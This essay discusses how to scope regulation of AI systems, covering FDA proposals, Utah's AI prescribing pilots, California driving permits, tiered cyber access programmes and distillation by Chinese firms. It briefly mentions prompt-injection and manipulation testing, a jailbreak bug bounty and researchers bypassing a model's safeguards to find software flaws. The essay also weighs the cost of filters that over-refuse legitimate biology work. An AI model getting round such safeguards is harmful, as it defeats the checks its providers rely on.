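Supporters can reply that a regulator has to list only the uses it has approved, just as a drug label does not have to name every disease the drug has not been shown to treat. But allowing only approved uses would sacrifice more value with AI than with drugs, because much of the value of a general-purpose model lies in small uses that nobody would pay to certify. A person who wanted help with a wedding speech would have to wait for approval or break the rules. The regulator could exempt harmless uses, but would then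 have to define which uses are harmless.

Some products have no fixed list of uses. BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a shared platform, and Hsu and colleagues accept that one profile for such a platform would be too broad to be meaningful. They instead propose a document that limits the autonomy, actions and data available to any agent an employee builds. It doesn't cover how well an agent does its job. So where uses are open-ended, even a scheme designed around particular uses relies on limits to what the system can do.

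Another objection is that users ignore warnings. A provider can write "not for medical use" in its terms while many customers ask about their chest pains. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper, addresses part of this problem, though it is not guidance and proposes no policy change. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares submissions to the agency, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the FDA would judge a product's output by its substance. If a chatbot pushes someone towards a particular treatment, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the answer less directive. The agency would also consider realistic long conversations, because general information can gradually turn into instructions to the patient.

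That approach stops a manufacturer from disclaiming what its medical device plainly does, but it does less about a general chatbot that nobody sells for medicine. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA did not explain which generative AI functions count as medical devices. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, says generative AI is hard to regulate partly because it is difficult to know where a device's intended use ends.

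A regulator could close some of the gap by considering a product's foreseeable uses as well as its intended ones. The EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, whose providers must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. But whether a system counts as high-risk usually depends on its intended purpose. A chatbot could therefore give a lot of unapproved medical advice without the requirement to evaluate misuse ever applying to its provider.

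### Deliberate misuse

Deliberate misuse is a more serious problem for use-by-use certification. No provider intends its model to help someone develop a biological weapon, so no list of approved uses will include it, and a person with that aim will not apply for a certificate. Assessors could approve a hundred legitimate uses of a model without learning how much it would help an attacker who had direct access to it.

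Wang and colleagues, who generally want to regulate applications, accept an exception for such cases. They would allow rules that target the technology itself if three conditions hold: rules about uses and consequences are impractical for the risk in question; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. They cite biological weapons as a possible case, because rules that took effect only after a catastrophe would come too late.

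With this exception, Wang and colleagues concede a good deal to people who would assess the model whatever its use. They criticise a vetoed California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. They object that an assessment of the model alone leaves out the users, the organisations and the many choices that shape real harm. But to apply their exception to biological weapons, a regulator would have to know which models posed the danger, and it probably could not find out without testing models. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about how many risks qualify for the exception.

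Another answer, from Wang and colleagues, is to look for barriers outside the AI system. In what they call the risk chain for a biological attack, someone with a harmful intention forms an idea, turns it into data such as a pathogen's genome, and then makes, grows, tests and releases the organism. Governments can intervene at several of these steps, for example by screening and monitoring the distribution of biological materials, or by licensing researchers who work with dangerous agents. Regulators should ask which existing rules depend on such barriers and whether AI weakens them. A model might replace months of reading and experimental design, find a route that uses uncontrolled materials, or make each step cheaper. This would weaken rules that rely on attackers' ignorance more than rules that restrict access to materials.

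Barriers outside the model can best substitute for assessing the model when an attack has to pass through the physical world. They work less well as a substitute when the threat is a cyberattack, which may need only a computer and a network connection and so leaves a government fewer places to intervene.

A use-based scheme can still test for some misuse without listing every forbidden use, because testers only have to show that they can push the system outside the permitted ones. According to Innolitics, the FDA paper includes a test of whether a device stays within its scope when people try to manipulate it. Testers would try hostile prompts, emotional pressure and instructions hidden in other material (prompt injection). A device would also fail if it refused too many legitimate requests. Passing would show that those particular attempts failed, but would not protect against theft of the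 weights.

### Licensing a model like a professional

Medical licensing offers a different way to deal with unlisted uses. Licensing authorities require evidence of competence across a field and a period of supervised practice, rather than listing every problem a doctor may treat. They then expect the doctor to handle unfamiliar cases and refer those beyond their competence.

Four health policy experts proposed treating medical AI in the same way, as Trang reported in *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* (2025). A developer would obtain a licence for the base model, and the licensing authority would specify the model's scope of practice. The model would have to reach minimum scores and then work for a period under supervision in an accredited clinic. After that, it would be retested regularly, and a board would handle complaints. Medical Dialogues' *From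 Software to Practitioner* compares this with the supervision of physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Patel and Blumenthal have made a similar proposal based on doctors' residency training. According to RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI*, their proposal leaves open whether the FDA or a new national board would certify the models.

A licence of this kind could cover far more than an indication while still excluding, say, legal advice. But its value depends on whether good exam results predict good work. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023 (Digital Health Insights, *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026), but AI has not replaced human clinicians. People who take the exam also spend years training with patients. A model may have seen the exam questions in its training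 data, which is one of the problems with public tests that the FDA paper identifies. A dangerous misconception in a licensed model could also affect patients at every hospital that uses it, rather than just one doctor's patients.

The FDA paper considers testing AI devices much as medical students are examined, but it does not adopt licensing. The agency reasons that it "may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", just as examiners cannot test a medical student on every future patient. It is considering a broad set of tests covering clinical knowledge, safety, communication and performance across different groups of patients, which would be followed by evidence from clinical settings. A manufacturer might, for example, run the device alongside normal care while hiding its answers from the staff, have it talk to actors playing patients, or carry out a prospective study. Axios'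 *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported that many devices might be judged against a panel of qualified clinicians or the median clinician in practice.

The FDA would evaluate the finished device for its intended use, "not the foundation model standing alone". The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Developers of base models could voluntarily file confidential information about them with the agency, and device makers could cite it with permission. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), this filing would not authorise the model for any device use. The agency would thus test for general competence but grant approval for a particular use, whereas the licence proposal would give the base model its own standing.

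Critics have mostly asked how this would work in practice. Covington notes that the FDA did not say how much testing each level of risk would require, or how the levels correspond to its existing device classes. The agency also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because studies before approval can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a specialist in device regulation doubts that the FDA would make this trade, since it has suggested similar ones before but been reluctant to make them.

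Lenz also raises a problem for any competence test. Manufacturers normally derive a test's pass mark from a specification of what the device should do. The FDA paper does not discuss how to write such a specification for a device whose outputs vary and which may keep changing, and Lenz thinks this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing. For a device that accepts any question a patient might type, writing the specification means deciding which questions it should answer and how well. A manufacturer that chose the exam to avoid listing uses would therefore still have to define them.

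## AI systems already authorised for limited uses

Two American states have already had to write specifications of this kind. Utah lets certain AI systems prescribe medicines from fixed lists, and California lets driverless cars operate in stated places and conditions. In both states, a company needs official approval to go beyond those limits.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI service run by the company Doctronic. The patient chooses one of about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

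Utah normally leaves that decision to licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such a rule for one company and one product for a limited period, if the agency in charge of the rule agrees. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the programme a "proving ground" whose main purpose is to gather evidence on whether to change the rule. The office does not regard a waiver as approval of the product.

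The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets Doctronic's limits. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The AI may renew a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The company may not use the agreement to offer any service outside its attached proposal, and any change to that proposal requires the state's written approval.

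The agreement also specifies the steps of a renewal. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the bottle or label. The system then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a database of prescription records. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician. Otherwise the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests, and decides whether a renewal fits clinical guidelines. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

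In October 2026, Utah went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health diagnose acne and issue the first prescription. The two pilots compare as follows:

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing existing prescriptions | Diagnosing and treating mild acne |
| Medicines | A list of about 190 | A short list of topical treatments, such as tretinoin and clindamycin |
| Exclusions | Controlled substances, new prescriptions, changes of dose | Oral drugs, severe acne, under-18s, pregnant or breastfeeding patients |
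| Physician approves first | 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | The next 1,000, then a monthly sample of 5–10% | Up to the 500th patient, then a weekly sample |

The table takes Nolla's review stages from *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy instead says that two physicians approve each prescription at first and that sampling at the end is monthly, not weekly. It also says a pilot can apply to advance only after the AI has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time and missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that makes the system block a case or hand it to a person. This performance condition matters more than the patient counts, because a pilot that advanced on counts alone would loosen its supervision even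 if the results were poor.

In Utah, a company running a pilot like Nolla's must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. The state can also end either pilot at any time and for any reason.

### How well Utah's limits hold

The drug lists are clearly bounded, so they pass the first test. The limits on patients are also precise, but the AI often has to judge whether a patient falls within them. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reported that Nolla's system must exclude anyone whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale, and that it works from facial images and clinical data. If it underrates a severe case, the same error takes it outside its authorised scope and gives the patient the wrong treatment, without raising any alarm.

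Doctronic's pilot began with little supporting evidence. The company's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI reached the same main diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study. It did not test prescription renewal, the task that Utah authorised. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether a long-term medicine still suits the patient.

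The pilot was supposed to fill this gap. At first, physicians had to approve only the first 250 patients' renewals before the AI could issue renewals alone. That averages little more than one renewal per drug across some 190 drugs. The state later changed the threshold to 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medicines, which matches the evidence to the scope much better.

Completing the first phase separately for each drug group takes much longer than completing it once. The drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If those are the groups, Doctronic needs at least 2,250 filled prescriptions to complete the first phase in all of them. The company received 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to figures that Doctronic gave the state and the radio station KUER published in October. At that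 pace, the first phase would take nearly three years, although popular groups would finish sooner. The low completion rate is not necessarily a failure, because the other requests may include cases that the AI was right to pass to a physician.

Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But according to Nonalgorithmic, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 of the reviewed renewals. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's figures on the state's behalf.

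The strictness of Nolla's condition of no missed hard stops depends on how many cases should have triggered one. Suppose 300 patients use the system and 30 of them should trigger a hard stop. Even if the AI catches all 30, its true miss rate could plausibly be almost one in ten. Testers could estimate this rate more precisely by running the system on many invented patients who should be excluded.

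The third test is whether anyone can see the system leaving its scope. Doctronic logs every decision and reports monthly to the state, but it has to report only harm it learns about. The AI may also lack the information that would show a renewal is unsafe. Levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine on the list, requires blood tests for safe use. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in public materials showing that the system can access a patient's laboratory results. They noted that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

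In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the pilot only after the launch and argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment. The Utah Department of Commerce acknowledged the next day, in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' health records and compared this with the information that clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is reasonable, since a busy doctor may also renew a prescription without looking at recent blood tests. But the doctor can usually look them up if something seems wrong.

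Utah's limits do best on the fourth test, enforcement. Ordinary software can block any drug that is not on Doctronic's list, whatever the AI recommends, and a pharmacist outside the company's control can query the prescription. The state has also narrowed the scope by removing two drugs from the list, butalbital (for headaches) and flecainide (for irregular heartbeats).

But Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot leaves open whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Doctronic would not say whether it had sought the FDA's permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A company could therefore stay within the scope a state has authorised and still lack an approval that federal law requires.

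### California's driving permits

California makes the operational design domain part of the permit. Under deployment rules adopted in 2018, a manufacturer had to describe the domain in its application and identify conditions, such as snow or fog, in which the car could not drive itself reliably. It also had to certify that it had designed the car to be incapable of driving itself outside the domain. Utah's agreement sets a similar built-in limit with its list of medicines, but it cannot do the same for an illness that a patient has not disclosed.

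Expanding a driverless taxi service in California can involve two agencies. The motor vehicle department authorises the driving, and the Public Utilities Commission authorises companies to carry paying passengers. In January 2024, Waymo submitted a revised passenger safety plan to the commission and asked to extend its paid driverless service to parts of Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula. Several local governments objected, but the commission's staff approved the expansion on 1 March.

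California's limits on area, road type and speed are clearly defined, and the car can use a map and its own instruments to check that it is within them. The weather limit is harder to check, because the car or its operator has to judge when snow or ice has built up "widely" before conditions become dangerous.

Test driving provides more direct evidence than a study of a different task, but the proposed minimum of 50,000 miles would reveal only frequent mistakes. In the United States, there is roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven, so a car could drive 50,000 miles without a serious crash and still be far more dangerous than a human driver. A company that already runs a large service elsewhere has better evidence, as long as the new area resembles the old one.

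The department can also stop a whole fleet. On 24 October 2023, it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, three weeks after a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Cruise could carry out the order because it operated every car in the fleet, but no single company could stop all use of a model whose weights anyone can download.

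### What a general-purpose model lacks

Each state authorises one task, so it can choose relevant evidence, such as agreement between the AI and physicians on renewals, and tell when a company wants to do something else. When Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions, it signed a separate agreement with a different company, which did not expand what Doctronic was allowed to do. A general-purpose model has no single task to compare a new use against.

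The systems also have only a few final actions available to them. Doctronic's AI can renew a prescription, refuse to renew it, or pass the case to a person. Its conversation with the patient may take many turns, but a reviewer can compare the final decision with what a physician would have done. A coding agent with internet access has no fixed set of actions, because each program it writes can perform new ones.

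Outcomes are also easier to count for systems authorised for limited uses. Regulators can count crashes per mile and disputed renewals per thousand, even if they miss some harm. It is much less clear what an assessor would count for a model that helps with business strategy in one conversation and a family argument in the next. Some mistakes would be obvious, but people often disagree about whether advice was good, and the provider rarely learns what happened afterwards.

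Having one accountable operator may be the most useful feature of these authorisations. Waymo runs its own cars and Doctronic runs its own service, so each company can observe and change its system. The provider of a general-purpose model, however, may have thousands of deployers, each of which controls part of what the model does.

Accountability can be unclear even with one operator. Utah requires a licensed physician's name on every prescription. But under the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division agrees not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the physician does not deal directly with the patient. Patients can still sue, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers nevertheless found terms of service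 that cap damages and require individual arbitration. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet decided whether the company would be responsible in the way a prescribing doctor is.

These authorisations also depend on older laws. Prescribing already required a licence, and driving was already heavily regulated, so each state had a permission that it could grant in part and withdraw. Most work that people give to general-purpose models needs no permission. To control an AI system's market research in the same way, a state would first have to ban unauthorised market research by AI, which few people would want.

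A general-purpose model could still work inside a system with these features. The Doctronic agreement covers only prescription renewals, not the company's free health chatbot, which had handled more than 14 million chats by the time of the proposal. Utah has therefore authorised a system to perform a particular act without approving everything its model can do. This supports certifying each use separately, at least for acts that already need a licence, but it does not address deliberate misuse.

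Mello also warned about scope creep, in which approval of one AI use soon leads to others. Utah's programme has widened quickly, from renewals in January to first prescriptions in October. But each step has its own agreement, which the state publishes, so the public can at least follow the expansion. When an office worker starts using a general assistant for medical questions, there is usually no comparable record.

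### When the model underneath changes

Doctronic's agreement names the company, the task and the medicines, but not the underlying model. It describes a "multi-agent AI system", requires the company to tell patients they are dealing with generative AI, and provides for a language model to review every patient interaction, so the service evidently relies on language models. The proposal describes the system as trained on established medical protocols, which could mean a purpose-built model or a general-purpose one the company adapted.

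If Doctronic replaced that model, the authorised task and the list of medicines would stay the same, so the change would not expand the scope. But the physicians' reviews would be evidence about the old model, so part of the evidence for the scope would no longer apply, even though the scope would remain formally valid.

The agreement has no specific rule for this. It requires written approval for changes to the proposal, but the proposal already provides for regular updates and for using clinical outcomes in training. The 2024 version of Utah's AI statute defined "artificial intelligence technology" as a computer system, application or other product that uses AI, so the service could count as the same technology even with a new model. California is stricter in at least one respect, since Waymo's new vehicle also went through the permit process.

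Some of Utah's safeguards would still work if the model were replaced, because the identity check, the prescription database and the list of medicines can all operate outside it. Safeguards that depend on the model's judgement might not, such as deciding which follow-up question to ask or when an answer is worrying enough to involve a physician. Nolla's restriction to preapproved treatments would likewise prevent a new model from prescribing anything else, but not from choosing the wrong treatment on the list.

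Routine monitoring would probably be too slow to catch a moderate decline. In its final phase, Doctronic's physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. At the pace of the first nine months, even a 10% sample would be about seven renewals a month. If a new model wrongly renewed one prescription in 20, the physicians would have about a 70% chance of seeing no mistake in the first month.

Returning the system to the first phase whenever its model changes would be safe but expensive. Developers often release new versions within months, so a pilot that needed years to complete its first phase might never leave it. The company might not control when the model changes, because a supplier could withdraw the old version.

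A cheaper approach would be to run a new model on cases Doctronic has already logged and compare the model's decisions with those of the reviewing physicians. This would work well for testing how the model judges a completed medical history, but less well for testing how it takes one. A new model might never ask the question that led an earlier patient to mention chest pain, and the old transcript could not show what that patient would have said instead. Doctronic could test the interview separately with actors playing patients, then have physicians approve a smaller number of real renewals before the new model worked alone.

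An authorisation could allow the model to be replaced by identifying the version in use, requiring notice before any replacement and stating which tests the new version must pass. Regulators can also approve some kinds of change in advance. Either way, the scope statement would have to cover the model as well as the task, even though the patient might not notice a change of model.

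## Limits on who may use a model

Utah's acne pilot excludes patients under 18, and Wegovy's liver indication excludes patients with cirrhosis. For a general-purpose model, the closest equivalent of a patient group is the user population, the people whom the scope statement allows to use the model. The match is imperfect because any harm from a drug falls mainly on the person who takes it, while someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers harms other people. A limit on users can therefore protect the users from the model's mistakes or protect other people from users who would misuse it.

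Protecting people other than the user is hardest when a request does not reveal its purpose. A request to find flaws in a server's software looks the same whether it comes from the server's owner or an attacker. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes this problem in both cybersecurity and biology. A provider that knows who is asking has information that a filter cannot get from the request alone.

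A scope statement could limit users in at least five ways. A limit by identity requires the provider to know who is behind an account, but a passport does not show whether its holder is competent or honest. A limit by expertise requires proof of skill, such as a professional certificate. It helps prevent mistakes from going unnoticed but may not prevent misuse. A limit by organisation might allow only one hospital's staff and let the hospital decide who counts as staff. A limit by age needs only a date of birth, but the check is weak if the provider takes the user's word for it. A limit by country can depend on a user's location, nationality or employer's location, and the same person may be allowed under one of these and excluded under another.

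### How tiered access works

Under tiered access, a provider relaxes a model's safeguards for users it has checked more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three tiers for security professionals. Two of them allow penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
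| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Penetration tests, writing code that exploits flaws | Penetration tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

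The process starts with verification. Individuals show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, describe their security work, and attest that they have certain protections, such as two-step login. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team must also provide proof of skill, such as certificates, published research or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

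On most products, the exemption takes effect only after an administrator at the approved organisation assigns access to particular roles or workspaces. The safeguards then allow the work that the tier covers, but Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier.

Anthropic also retains data on approved users' activity with Mythos models for 30 days by default, though some customers with existing exemptions can avoid this. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. When an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds the number of users its tier allows, all its workspaces automatically lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

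OpenAI's equivalent for cybersecurity is Daybreak. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* describes two tiers, Blue and Red. When deciding what to approve, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. In its coding app, an approved user turns on reduced refusals for a particular request, so the ordinary safeguards can stay in place for other work. Since September 2026, individual members have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device. Those without one return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the company does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

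These programmes already resemble scope statements, because they specify the users, the work and the minimum security. Unlike drug approval, they ask applicants for evidence about themselves, and nobody tests how the model performs when that group uses it.

### How access to Mythos widened

Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. It gave access to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same month, it released Mythos 5 to this restricted group and made Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, available to the public.

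By October, security professionals could apply for Mythos through the verification programme, which let individuals apply for its lowest tier. An independent researcher with a passport could therefore apply to use a kind of model that only selected organisations could use six months earlier. The current version, Mythos 5.2, is also open to vetted life scientists through a separate programme.

The evidence that accompanied the June expansion was mainly about benefits. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. That is good evidence that defenders find the model useful, but it does not measure how often approved users misuse it or lose control of their accounts. The early partners included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have large security departments,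 so their record may not predict what happens when a two-person consultancy gets access.

For Fable, Anthropic instead offered evidence about the safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. This evidence suits a product for the general public, because the provider assumes some users will be hostile. It is less relevant to Mythos, whose approved users do not face all those safeguards.

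For Mythos, the most useful evidence would probably come from the retained records. Anthropic could report how many approved accounts it had investigated, how many it had removed, and whether the rate rose as smaller organisations joined. A regulator could make each expansion of access depend on those figures, much as Utah lets its prescribing pilots advance only after enough cases have been reviewed.

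Anthropic also planned to match exemptions to users' professions. When it launched Fable 5, it proposed giving selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards. A scope statement could also limit each exemption to the user's field, since a virologist, for example, rarely needs help with hacking.

### What a trial with novices can show

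Evidence can depend closely on who took part in a study, as a large laboratory trial illustrates. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the separate filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

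Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They received safety training and a short course on using AI models, but no scientific instructions. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. To complete the core set, a participant had to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA correctly, and produce a virus of a type used in gene therapy.

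Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of significance. People with AI models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

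With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their results are compatible with AI users completing the core tasks at anywhere from a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

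The trial included no experts, and the models often gave its participants incorrect DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. Experts might therefore gain more from the same model, or they might gain less because they already know most of the information it could provide.

The trial's result also can't be assumed to hold for later models. A year after the trial ended, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help a malicious user. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their trial as a worst-case estimate, partly because better tools and interfaces could make models more useful.

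Even for novices, the effect of access to a model depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on biology problems that people solve at a computer. A regulator might conclude from that study alone that novices should not have the models, but might see little reason to stop them after reading only the laboratory trial.

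The access programmes place the fewest restrictions on experts, whom Hong and colleagues did not study. This can be reasonable, because experts have the most legitimate uses for the model and verification makes them easier to hold responsible. But the argument depends on trusting the experts, and it provides no evidence that the model would add little to what a dishonest expert could already do.

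### How well providers know their users

A limit on users can be clear but impossible to apply. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July. The limit was well bounded, since a person either holds US nationality or does not, but it failed the third test because Anthropic could not tell which users held it. Even the cybersecurity programme's identity checks would not fully solve this, because Anthropic accepts driving licences, which often do not show nationality.

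The order also responded to a weakness in the safeguards by limiting who could use the model. It followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order.

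A dispute over distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, provides the strongest evidence that providers do not know their ordinary customers. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hides where requests come from, and resellers that automatically obscure information about users. When a provider tried to block one route, automated systems switched to another.

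Anthropic disclosed in February that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could also reach that number, which helps explain why this misuse is hard to notice. The agencies therefore advise providers to compare activity across companies, cloud platforms and resellers. They also list Fable 5 among the models that Moonshot exploited, even though Anthropic had launched it with a filter meant to catch distillation.

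Chinese officials had already answered the general complaint at a meeting in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from a US official quoted in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. The officials' defense of the technique has merit, since distillation is legal and common, and the US agencies themselves call it legitimate and useful. Two people familiar with Chinese developers also disputed Washington's view that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up.

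The evidence about access still stands. If the agencies are right about shared subscriptions and intermediaries, American providers served many customers whom their own rules excluded, whether or not those customers used the answers unlawfully. The evidence is weaker for vetted users, because the models that the agencies list for DeepSeek and Moonshot were available to the general public. Those campaigns therefore did not test the stricter checks on people who apply for Mythos.

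Better identity checks also cannot screen people who use another company's model distilled from the provider's own. In one project that Reuters described, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, built 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train a model from Alibaba. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, but people who use the new model may benefit from some of the original's abilities without opening an account with its provider.

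Deployers can pass on access more directly by building a product around the model. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme covers only an organisation's internal work unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers. In an approved managed service, the deployer's staff use the model and review the results, and customers never type prompts or see the raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely. This boundary is sensible because the provider has checked the deployer but not the deployer's customers.

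The mix of users in an organisation can change without anyone breaking a rule. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval for Defense Access applies to every user, and the organisation cannot limit it to some of them. Suppose a small security firm gets approval when all ten of its employees are analysts, then hires five salespeople and adds them to the plan. A third of its users now have an exemption that their work does not require. The Enterprise plan avoids this by assigning access to roles, provided that administrators keep the roles up to date.

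### The cost of refusing legitimate users

Checks and filters mostly affect people who mean no harm. At launch, Fable's safeguards sent fewer than 5% of sessions to a weaker model. Suppose the figure was 4% and one session in 100,000 was malicious. Even if the safeguards caught every malicious session, they would redirect about 4,000 legitimate sessions for each one.

The burden was heaviest in biology, where Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all requests at first. In August it changed the filter, which reduced these interruptions by about 85% in its own tests and helped people with everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Fable remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Such a filter might obstruct work like one of Anthropic's own examples, in which scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components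 of snake venom.

A person whom Fable turns away still gets an answer from a weaker model, which reduces the loss, but that person may be competing with someone who has full access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies now help to decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Formal requirements can also favour established firms, because a talented newcomer may not meet them. If a testing company has no accreditation or other proof that Anthropic lists, it must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security.

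These burdens are easier to justify for work such as attacking power grids, where one dishonest user could do enormous damage and few people have a legitimate reason to ask. They are much harder to justify for broad fields such as biology, where thousands of researchers may need the same help. A regulator that approved a user population would have to consider the people it excluded and give them some way to challenge the decision. Under Anthropic's programme, rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the second application.

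## Limits on tools, permissions and autonomy

Anthropic and OpenAI vet who may use their strongest models, but a vetted user can still ask for very different things. A security analyst might ask a model to explain a software flaw, or might let it work as an agent that logs in to the company's servers and repairs the flaw overnight.

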